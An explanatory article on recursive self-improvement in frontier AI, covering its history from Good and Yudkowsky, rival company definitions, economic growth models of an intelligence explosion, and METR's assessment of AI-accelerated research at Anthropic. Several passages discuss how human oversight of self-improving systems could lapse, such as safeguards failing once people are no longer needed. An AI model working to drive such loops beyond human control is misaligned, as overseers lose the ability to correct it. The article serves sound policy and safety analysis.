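# Recursive self-improvement and the calls for verifiable, coordinated oversight of frontier AI

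## How frontier AI is built and what recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve their successors, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for decades it was speculation about future machines. By 2026 it had become a practical matter for the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, because they had handed most of their programming and a growing share of their research to the models. AI companies, many of their employees and a number of governments then called for ways to slow this development or oversee it jointly. They did not all mean the same thing by RSI, which affects what such oversight would cover.

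### From data to a finished model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than writing them by hand. In pretraining, they feed the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and have it predict each next one. After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues whatever text it receives.

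Later training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. They also give it tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the patterns behind the successful ones. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits it with some of the past year's gains in coding and mathematics.

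Before a large training run, developers test new designs, data and training methods on small models, because a mistake in a large run is expensive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Together these make up AI research and development, or AI R and D. Developers also evaluate each model for its abilities, for the harm it could help someone do, and for misalignment, a difference between what the model pursues and what its developers intend.

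Most American developers release a model by selling access to it while keeping the weights on their own servers. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers often use a new model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Agents now do much of this internal work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a model in a loop that observes the state of its task, acts (by running code, for instance) and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The survey calls the surrounding instructions, tools and memory the harness.

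All of this takes compute, or computing work, which developers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips and time. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the trained model, called inference, takes only about 2N operations per token, so the compute used to train this model could in principle produce about 30 trillion tokens of output. After a training run, a developer can therefore use the same chips to run many copies of the new model, and some of those copies can work on the next one.

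As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are some months behind and publish the best open-weight models.

### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's revision

The British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, briefly described the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He expected an "explosion" once people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities,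 such a machine could design even better ones. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

Many later quotations stop there, but in the text that Gizmodo reprints, Good's sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. So the founding statement of the idea made the benefit depend on control, although Good gave no method for achieving it.

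The argument also doesn't establish how much better each new machine will be, or how much harder the next improvement will be. If difficulty grows by a larger factor than ability at each step, progress slows down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to popularise RSI, worked on this problem from the 2000s onwards. His early term was "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. A seed AI could start with minimal intelligence, whereas Good's process began with a machine already far more intelligent than any human.

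Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, then restated the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, but warned that he did not intend an argument by analogy. The key number for a reactor is k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round of fission. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the Chicago reactor of 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

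For AI, Yudkowsky sketched three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. A system that invests a million units of work would gain about 14 units of ability, and investing those 14 would add roughly 0.00001 more. In the "intelligence combustion", returns stay slightly above break-even and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the "intelligence explosion", which is the only case Good's "unquestionably" covers, a system reinvests its gains quickly and at high returns by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware.

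Current models' abilities lie mostly in weights produced by training, and making a better model takes a whole process of data, experiments and training runs. The picture of a program editing its own source code therefore fits them poorly, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates recursive self-improvement from the idea of one AI rewriting itself. The loop can run through a research organisation of agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, as long as improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. More AI participation does not by itself prove that such a loop exists.

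### Degrees of self-improvement

RSI can be thought of as a range with four degrees. In the first, AI is a tool, as when a programmer asks a chatbot for a few lines of code and decides what to do with them. In the second, people set goals and check results, while AI agents do most of the execution, such as writing code and running experiments. In the third, AI leads projects. Someone still gives it the problem, but it also chooses the hypotheses, plans the experiments and judges when an approach has failed. The fourth is full RSI, the limiting case, in which AI designs and builds its successor without needing any human work.

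Anthropic describes its own history using a similar scale of five stages. In the first, from 2021 to 2023, people wrote all the code. Chatbots came next, then coding agents, then autonomous agents that delegate work to other agents, which is the stage Anthropic was at in June 2026. The last stage, "closing the loop", has no date. A company can be at several stages at once. In April 2026, while people still chose most of Anthropic's research directions, it published a project in which agents designed every experiment on a problem in AI safety. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. AI led this project, but the project was narrow and a computer could calculate the score.

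The phrase "necessary work" is ambiguous when applied to full RSI. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of definitions since 1965, quotes three relevant milestones from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A field reaches "adequacy" when AIs could just barely continue the work if all the people left. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed progress up. If "necessary" means that work would stop without people, full RSI arrives at adequacy, though progress might then be very slow. If it means that work would slow down without them, full RSI arrives only around supremacy. People lose the ability to stop the work by leaving at the first point, and a company gains a commercial reason to exclude them at the second. A safeguard that relies on people being needed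 would fail somewhere between the two.

Whether a system counts as RSI can depend on what it improves as well as on how much of the work AI does. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the term for systems that get better at improving themselves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out Yampolskiy's three levels. Self-modification changes a program without necessarily improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites its code. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed framework, as in an automated search for better network designs, and runs into diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the mechanism of improvement itself. The July 2026 paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached this level.

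*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classifies methods by what a system improves (its behaviour in use, its weights, its evaluator or the research process) and who validates the change. A person may review each change, a person may audit an automatic signal, or nobody may review anything, which the survey calls a closed loop. Its main distinction concerns the evaluator, meaning whatever decides that one version is better than another. Bounded self-refinement works against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, with nothing fixed to constrain it. Nearly all the papers fall on the bounded side, with a person still auditing the outcome. But the survey covers published research, which may never include the most advanced work inside frontier companies.

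### What the companies mean by the term

Anthropic's definition is the strictest of the companies'. In a June 2026 essay, it used RSI for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added, "We are not there yet." The essay also refers to "full" recursive self-improvement, even though its definition already excludes anything partial.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in the same month, describes RSI far more broadly, as a state in which "AI development is itself accelerated by AI", and reports early signs of it in today's systems. Taken literally, this description would cover any AI tool that saves a researcher time. Yet OpenAI also wants government to measure "progress toward" RSI, so the document seems to treat RSI as both a present trend and a future threshold.

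Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a middle position in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for a dynamic, "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", and reports that it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Three months of progress may explain part of the change from "not there yet" to "starting to happen", since Amodei dates a sharp acceleration to about the summer. Progress cannot explain all of it, because his evidence for RSI at Anthropic is a link to the June essay, in which the company had written that RSI had not arrived.

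Suppose agents write most of a company's code, people choose the research directions, and new models arrive faster than before. Under OpenAI's wording, this is RSI. Under Amodei's, it is the beginning of RSI, and under Anthropic's, it is a trend that might lead there. All three could agree on every fact about the company and still describe it differently. Clark has suggested two terms, which Cunningham also records. In "maximalist" RSI, a system designs its own successor, while in "prosaic" RSI, the productivity of AI companies starts to compound. Readers learn little from a headline that RSI has or has not begun unless they know which kind the speaker means.

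A fourth definition comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a policy programme. It describes a system that improves its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Unlike the looser definitions, this one requires a second round of improvement, so a single speed-up is not enough.

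### Four hard cases

The table applies the four definitions literally to existing and near-term practices. Where a definition's wording does not settle a case, the entry gives the condition that would.

| Practice | OpenAI: AI accelerates AI development | Amodei: AI increasingly builds the next generation | Institute for Security and Technology: the improved system improves itself further | Anthropic: AI builds its successor autonomously |
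|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes code, people review it | Yes, if it saves time overall | Yes, as an early form | If the code yields a better model that continues the work | No |
| AI designs chips | Yes, once the chips speed up development | Unclear | No; hardware is not on its list | No, on its own |
| AI speeds up a training script | Yes | Yes, as an early form | If the next model finds further gains | No |
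| A model generates its successor's training data | Yes, if it replaces slower work | Arguably | If the better model repeats the step | No |

How closely people review AI-written code varies. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. An automated reviewer, also Claude, reads each proposed change first, and human review has become a bottleneck. Under that pressure, a person may study every line or just approve a summary, and both count as review. The kind of code also matters, since an AI-written fix to a customer's export button does nothing to improve the next model.

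Chips bring in a different difficulty, which is delay. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts chip designs, along with network architectures and training algorithms, among the products of RSI even in its narrowest sense. A better chip gives the next model more compute, but a factory has to make it first, so this loop is far slower than one made of software. Yudkowsky's explosive case depended on this distinction, since it involved gains that an AI can reinvest without waiting for new chip factories. It also matters which system improves. A specialised program that lays out circuits does not get better at that task when someone trains a language model on the resulting chips. The loop closes only if the language model, or something built with its help, takes over the next chip design.

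The training script is the closest to a laboratory test of the idea. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year with successive models, though Anthropic warns against reading that as a speed-up of real training. One such run is at most weak RSI on Yampolskiy's scale, because people fixed both the goal and the measure. It would become part of a stronger loop if developers used the faster code to train a new model and this made that model better at writing faster code. Anthropic's results establish that later models are better at the task, but not that earlier models' speed-ups caused the improvement.

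The loose definitions of RSI stretch furthest when applied to training data. *From AGI to ASI* treats data-driven loops as a distinct mechanism of RSI, and Chen and colleagues found 340 papers on systems that generate data, rewards or teaching signals for their own training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already works this way, as the model learns from its own successful attempts. If that counts as RSI, so does ordinary model development. But in most such methods, the model supplies raw material for a process that people designed, and its gains are limited by the quality of the signal that sorts good data from bad. Chen and colleagues report that when the signal is poor, the system confirms its own errors, or its outputs lose quality and variety from one round to the next. An agent that decided what data its successor needed, produced it, and changed the test for good data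 would be very different, even if the data looked the same.

### Salvaggio's objection and the needs of a law

In November 2026 Salvaggio asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Salvaggio argues that in practice each loop consists of an automated signal that stands in for human judgment on a particular task, and that the loop is only as good as that signal. Gains on tasks with checkable answers do not show that a system can improve everything else its own improvement would require. Many agents with the same training also lack the variety that real progress needs. Salvaggio expects that, like a microphone howling in front of its own loudspeaker, they will converge if left to themselves.

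*From AGI to ASI* uses "self" in a purely structural sense, with no philosophical implications: the process refers back to itself, and no single entity has to persist from one model to the next. This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to say where the system's boundary lies. If the system is only the model, it does not improve once it is finished, but helps to make another one. If it includes the whole company, with its staff and data centres, it has been improving itself since the day the company opened. Every claim about RSI depends on a boundary between these two, but that boundary is rarely stated. Salvaggio's worry about convergence is separate. It is a prediction about how such loops will behave, so experiments can test it, and a better definition would not resolve it.

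Amodei can argue that AI development is accelerating and that oversight may fall behind without setting an exact threshold for RSI, and his argument loses little if some of the examples turn out to be marginal. A law needs a more precise definition because it attaches duties and penalties to the term. Engineers have to know in advance whether an act is covered, and inspectors have to be able to find out afterwards. Neither company's definition would work for this purpose. A ban on RSI as OpenAI defines it would cover the autocomplete function in a programmer's editor. A ban based on Anthropic's definition would apply only once a system could already build its successor alone, which is late for a precaution, and a developer could avoid it by keeping one employee in a nominal role.

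Progress towards RSI is also hard to measure. OpenAI recommends that companies track their progress and that independent assessors examine the figures, but it concedes that policymakers "lack reliable ways to measure progress toward it". It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI, to develop such measures urgently. Until they exist, a legal duty that depends on the degree of RSI would rely on each company's assessment of itself.

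A workable rule would probably have to name specific acts rather than recursive self-improvement itself. It could specify, for example, which changes to a large model's training code, data or evaluation criteria need a person's approval, and what that person must examine before giving it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly demands that anyone who speaks of autonomous self-improvement specify how much humans are involved and where. Where they are involved may matter more to a regulator, because one person who decides what counts as a better model has more control over the process than a hundred who check its code for bugs.

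## Whether AI-driven research would speed up or level off

Yudkowsky's fizzle and explosion differ in how much ability a system gains from each round of improvement. Most recent work on RSI studies this by adapting a model from economics to AI. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain why steady technological growth takes more and more researchers. The model reduces the question to a single number, r. RSI researchers disagree about the value of r and about how much it leaves out.

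### The growth model

Let A be the level of AI software. The simplest measure is efficiency, so that A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much of the same work. Let E be research effort, counted in researchers, whether human or AI. The model is then:

growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

Here c is a constant and λ measures how much extra researchers help. With λ = 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of progress, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, once the software is twice as good, a team of the same size improves it at half the percentage rate.

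A team that never grows therefore slows down. Fields from agriculture to computer hardware have kept up their pace only by adding researchers, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Full automation would change where the researchers come from. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives:

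growth rate of A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement adds more research effort than the next improvement needs, and growth speeds up. The usual way to write this is r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays at a constant percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1. (Readers who go on to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, will find r used for the exponent 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point but is otherwise a different number unless β is 1.)

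Suppose that β = 1 and that the first doubling of A takes six months. At a constant rate, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, would take five years. With λ = 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each one takes about 13% less time than the last. Ten doublings then take just under three years, and the eleventh takes six weeks. With λ = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing but never stops, even though AI does all the work. Ten doublings then take 15 years, and the eleventh takes four years.

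The ratio r gives the direction of change but not its speed. Setting λ = 0.9 and β = 0.75 also gives r = 1.2, but each doubling is only about 10% shorter than the last. Jones would have found these values more natural, because his model limits λ to at most 1. A λ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress.

### Why acceleration has to end

In the fast case, the doublings take 6 months, 5.2 months, 4.5 months and so on. This series adds up to about 46 months, so the model, taken literally, implies infinitely many doublings in less than four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and treats the infinity as a sign that the model must break down before then.

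Chan and colleagues conclude that r must eventually fall below 1, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only operate so fast. Individual programs also have limits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that code already using half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process that are easy to check and then stalls on the rest. But nobody knows how far today's software is from its overall limits, and a thousandfold improvement would be enormous even if growth stopped there.

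Time is a more immediate limit. Ord points to the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to a better one that can take over the research. In the fast case above, software's doubling time falls to three months by the sixth doubling, about two years in. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so later doublings would have to take less time than one such run. A company could make each new model a bigger improvement, or keep improving a finished model with further training. But Ord shows that if the generation time has a fixed minimum, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvements become. Proposed rules that make a company wait before using a new model for AI research would create such a minimum.

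Software progress could accelerate very quickly without reaching infinity in a finite time. In Ord's example, the level of software, A, improves at a rate proportional to A · log A. It eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. The usual equations don't cover this kind of growth because they use only powers of A for the rate of improvement.

### The work that stays slow

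So far AI has done all the research. If people still do some of it, Amdahl's law applies. The law comes from computing, where engineers use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI made 80% of the work instant, the other 20% would still take as long as before, so the whole job would be at most five times as fast. If AI did the 80% ten times as fast, the overall speed-up would be about 3.6. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that tripling the pace of software progress would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI R&D tasks. By the same calculation, known as Amdahl's law, AI would have to do that 75% nine times as fast as people do. Anthropic uses this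 law to explain its bottleneck in human code review.

The limit on the speedup rises as AI takes over more of the work, from twentyfold at 95% automation to a hundredfold at 99%. Fist and Khan, of the think tank the Institute for Progress, cite a simple forecast by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which AI automates over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. A lasting acceleration therefore depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks, which is hard to infer from today's share alone.

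Amdahl's law also assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part. In real research, a team short of good ideas can partly compensate by testing more mediocre ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that people whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks, and that extra output on one task can partly replace output on another. If tasks cannot replace each other at all, Tadepalli's formula gives the same fivefold limit at 80% automation. With a moderate degree of substitution, borrowed from models of the wider economy, the limit is about 62-fold. No one has measured the degree of substitution in AI research, so the true limit could be much higher than fivefold, which is the strictest case.

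### Scarce compute for experiments

AI systems doing research without people would still have to test their ideas, and most tests involve training a model. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental and depends on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets results, and gives this as a reason to think AI can automate AI research. But if progress depends on experiments, compute is the obvious bottleneck, because a million AI researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people use now.

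Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for how much output comes from given inputs. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour (human or AI) and γ is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more labour can replace experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and each is of little use without the other.

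Fixed compute limits the gain when ρ is negative. If K and L both start at 1 and only L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, so F can never exceed γ^(1/ρ). The table shows how far research effort rises if labour and compute have equal weight.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 15 | 32 |
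| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 2,550 | No limit |

A 10,000-fold increase is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as current ones. Whether this makes research twice as fast or thousands of times as fast depends almost entirely on σ. The researcher Tom Davidson works through the second row in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and finds that research would speed up about 30-fold before leveling off, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

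Complementarity also changes the condition for lasting acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a limit and progress fades unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed team of human researchers would then already have been enough for an explosion.

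They also made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI companies. Their 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if compute is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have shifted strongly towards it. They estimate σ from the strength of that shift.

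Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted compute in raw operations, σ was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second result reflects how fast frontier models have grown, which has made such experiments more expensive relative to pay even as chips got cheaper. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute an experiment needs but enlarge the frontier model by the same factor.

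Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute and applied this ratio to every company in every year. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, puts 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 into experiments and 10% into final training runs. An error in the ratio matters only if it varies, as it would if the true ratio changed over the decade. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the two estimates fall on opposite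 sides of 1, where the condition for an explosion changes.

The history of AI research offers some evidence against a tight bottleneck. In the comments on Davidson's post, a reader objected that the ratio of labour to compute has varied by orders of magnitude, and that if the two were strong complements, a shortage of one would have halted progress by now. Davidson found this convincing against the simple version of the formula, but less so against the version with near-frontier experiments. The dispute therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. Developers already extrapolate from small training runs, as Chan and colleagues note, and better methods could get more out of the same compute. But some improvements show their value only at large scale, so researchers could not find them by thinking harder about small models.

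### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from periods of steady growth. If software efficiency (A) has grown at a constant rate, then rising effort has just balanced the growing difficulty of ideas, and r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles twice while effort doubles once, r is 2. However, both growth rates are hard to measure.

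*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) applied this method to several areas of software and argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up from Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), simulated the process, including the initial jump in speed and the distance to the limits of software. Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compared gains in training efficiency with the number of people publishing papers in each field. Tadepalli compares these estimates with a new one and with an older result from computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

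| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency gains in several domains | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

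Most of the central values are above 1, which favours acceleration, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimates are also less independent than they look. Both Forethought papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, and the same few researchers contributed to several rows. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

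Small differences in r have large consequences. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 24% less time than the last, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that λ and β stay constant and that nothing else becomes a bottleneck. If r were 0.73, the low end of the range for computer vision, progress under full automation would slow down.

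Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate relaxes the assumption of full automation. Older models treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it has already taken over, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. Lasting acceleration requires a return above 1 on both. People remain the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks if only capability does.

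Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency research at 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 a year at frontier companies. The estimate for capability is 3.45, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and data on how long such tasks take people. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varying inputs, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so acceleration would occur in fewer cases if that compute were a serious bottleneck. It also gives little weight to the possibility that AI will choose research directions better than any human, which would make acceleration more likely.

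### What would change the answer

The growth rate of efficiency accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth showed acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The sources for this growth rate give estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. The lowest comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Tadepalli gives this source a weight of one-sixth. If it were the only source, r would be about 0.1.

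That is an extreme reading, but it exposes a weakness in every estimate in the table. The estimates all come from years when compute grew rapidly, but they are meant to predict what happens when compute stays fixed. If past improvements worked mainly because models kept getting bigger, the gains would stop once models stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have found methods that suit large models because larger models were always coming. With fixed compute, they would look for other methods and might find them. The historical data cannot show which explanation is right, because no frontier company has tried to make progress without more compute.

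The choice of research inputs matters almost as much. Tadepalli counts only staff, and adding compute for experiments raises the growth of inputs to 1.15 a year and lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8, which turns the predicted acceleration into a slowdown. Most estimates also leave out gains made after pretraining, which makes r look too low.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether AI that still works alongside people has already started a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If AI had made researchers four times as productive over that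 period, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggests, each point would have added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is too high, so the true gain was probably further below the threshold. They also think the gain per point is rising.

This threshold depends on the same uncertain input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold once all stages of training are included. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough. Research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months, and counting that growth would push the threshold back up. Outsiders can't tell which effect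 is larger without knowing how companies divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and AI labour, and Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for AI labour.

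## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The growth models depend on figures that only the companies hold. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team from the nonprofit METR studied many of Anthropic's figures: benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about fifteen employees but did not try out the unreleased models.

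METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Readers can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

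### A steeper line since October 2025

The part that can be checked relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or statistical method, and these choices matter more.

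A score on such an index has no natural unit. One more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. An index has to assume how widely tasks are spread in difficulty. If the hardest tasks are far apart in difficulty, a model that has just begun to solve them has improved a lot, and recent progress looks fast. If they are close together, the same results look ordinary. Depending on these assumptions, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

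Anthropic's newer, unreleased models make it hard to argue that the company made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public models alone could support that argument. The unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

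METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a possible reason in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor. Each company sped up once, at different times, so the two changes do not show that the industry's frontier sped up twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have sped up later because it took a year longer to get large-scale reasoning training to work.

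METR partly accepts the point, warning that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make Anthropic's later increase look larger than it was. However, a new training method should change the pace of progress only once, while growing help from AI should have a stronger effect with each better model. Anthropic's internal metrics on reinforcement learning are the obvious place to look for this difference. METR had access to them, but outsiders cannot repeat the check from the public version.

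### Separating AI from compute and staff

Even a real doubling could come from more chips or more people. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in that compute as the explanation. It could not isolate the effect of staff growth as cleanly. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas.

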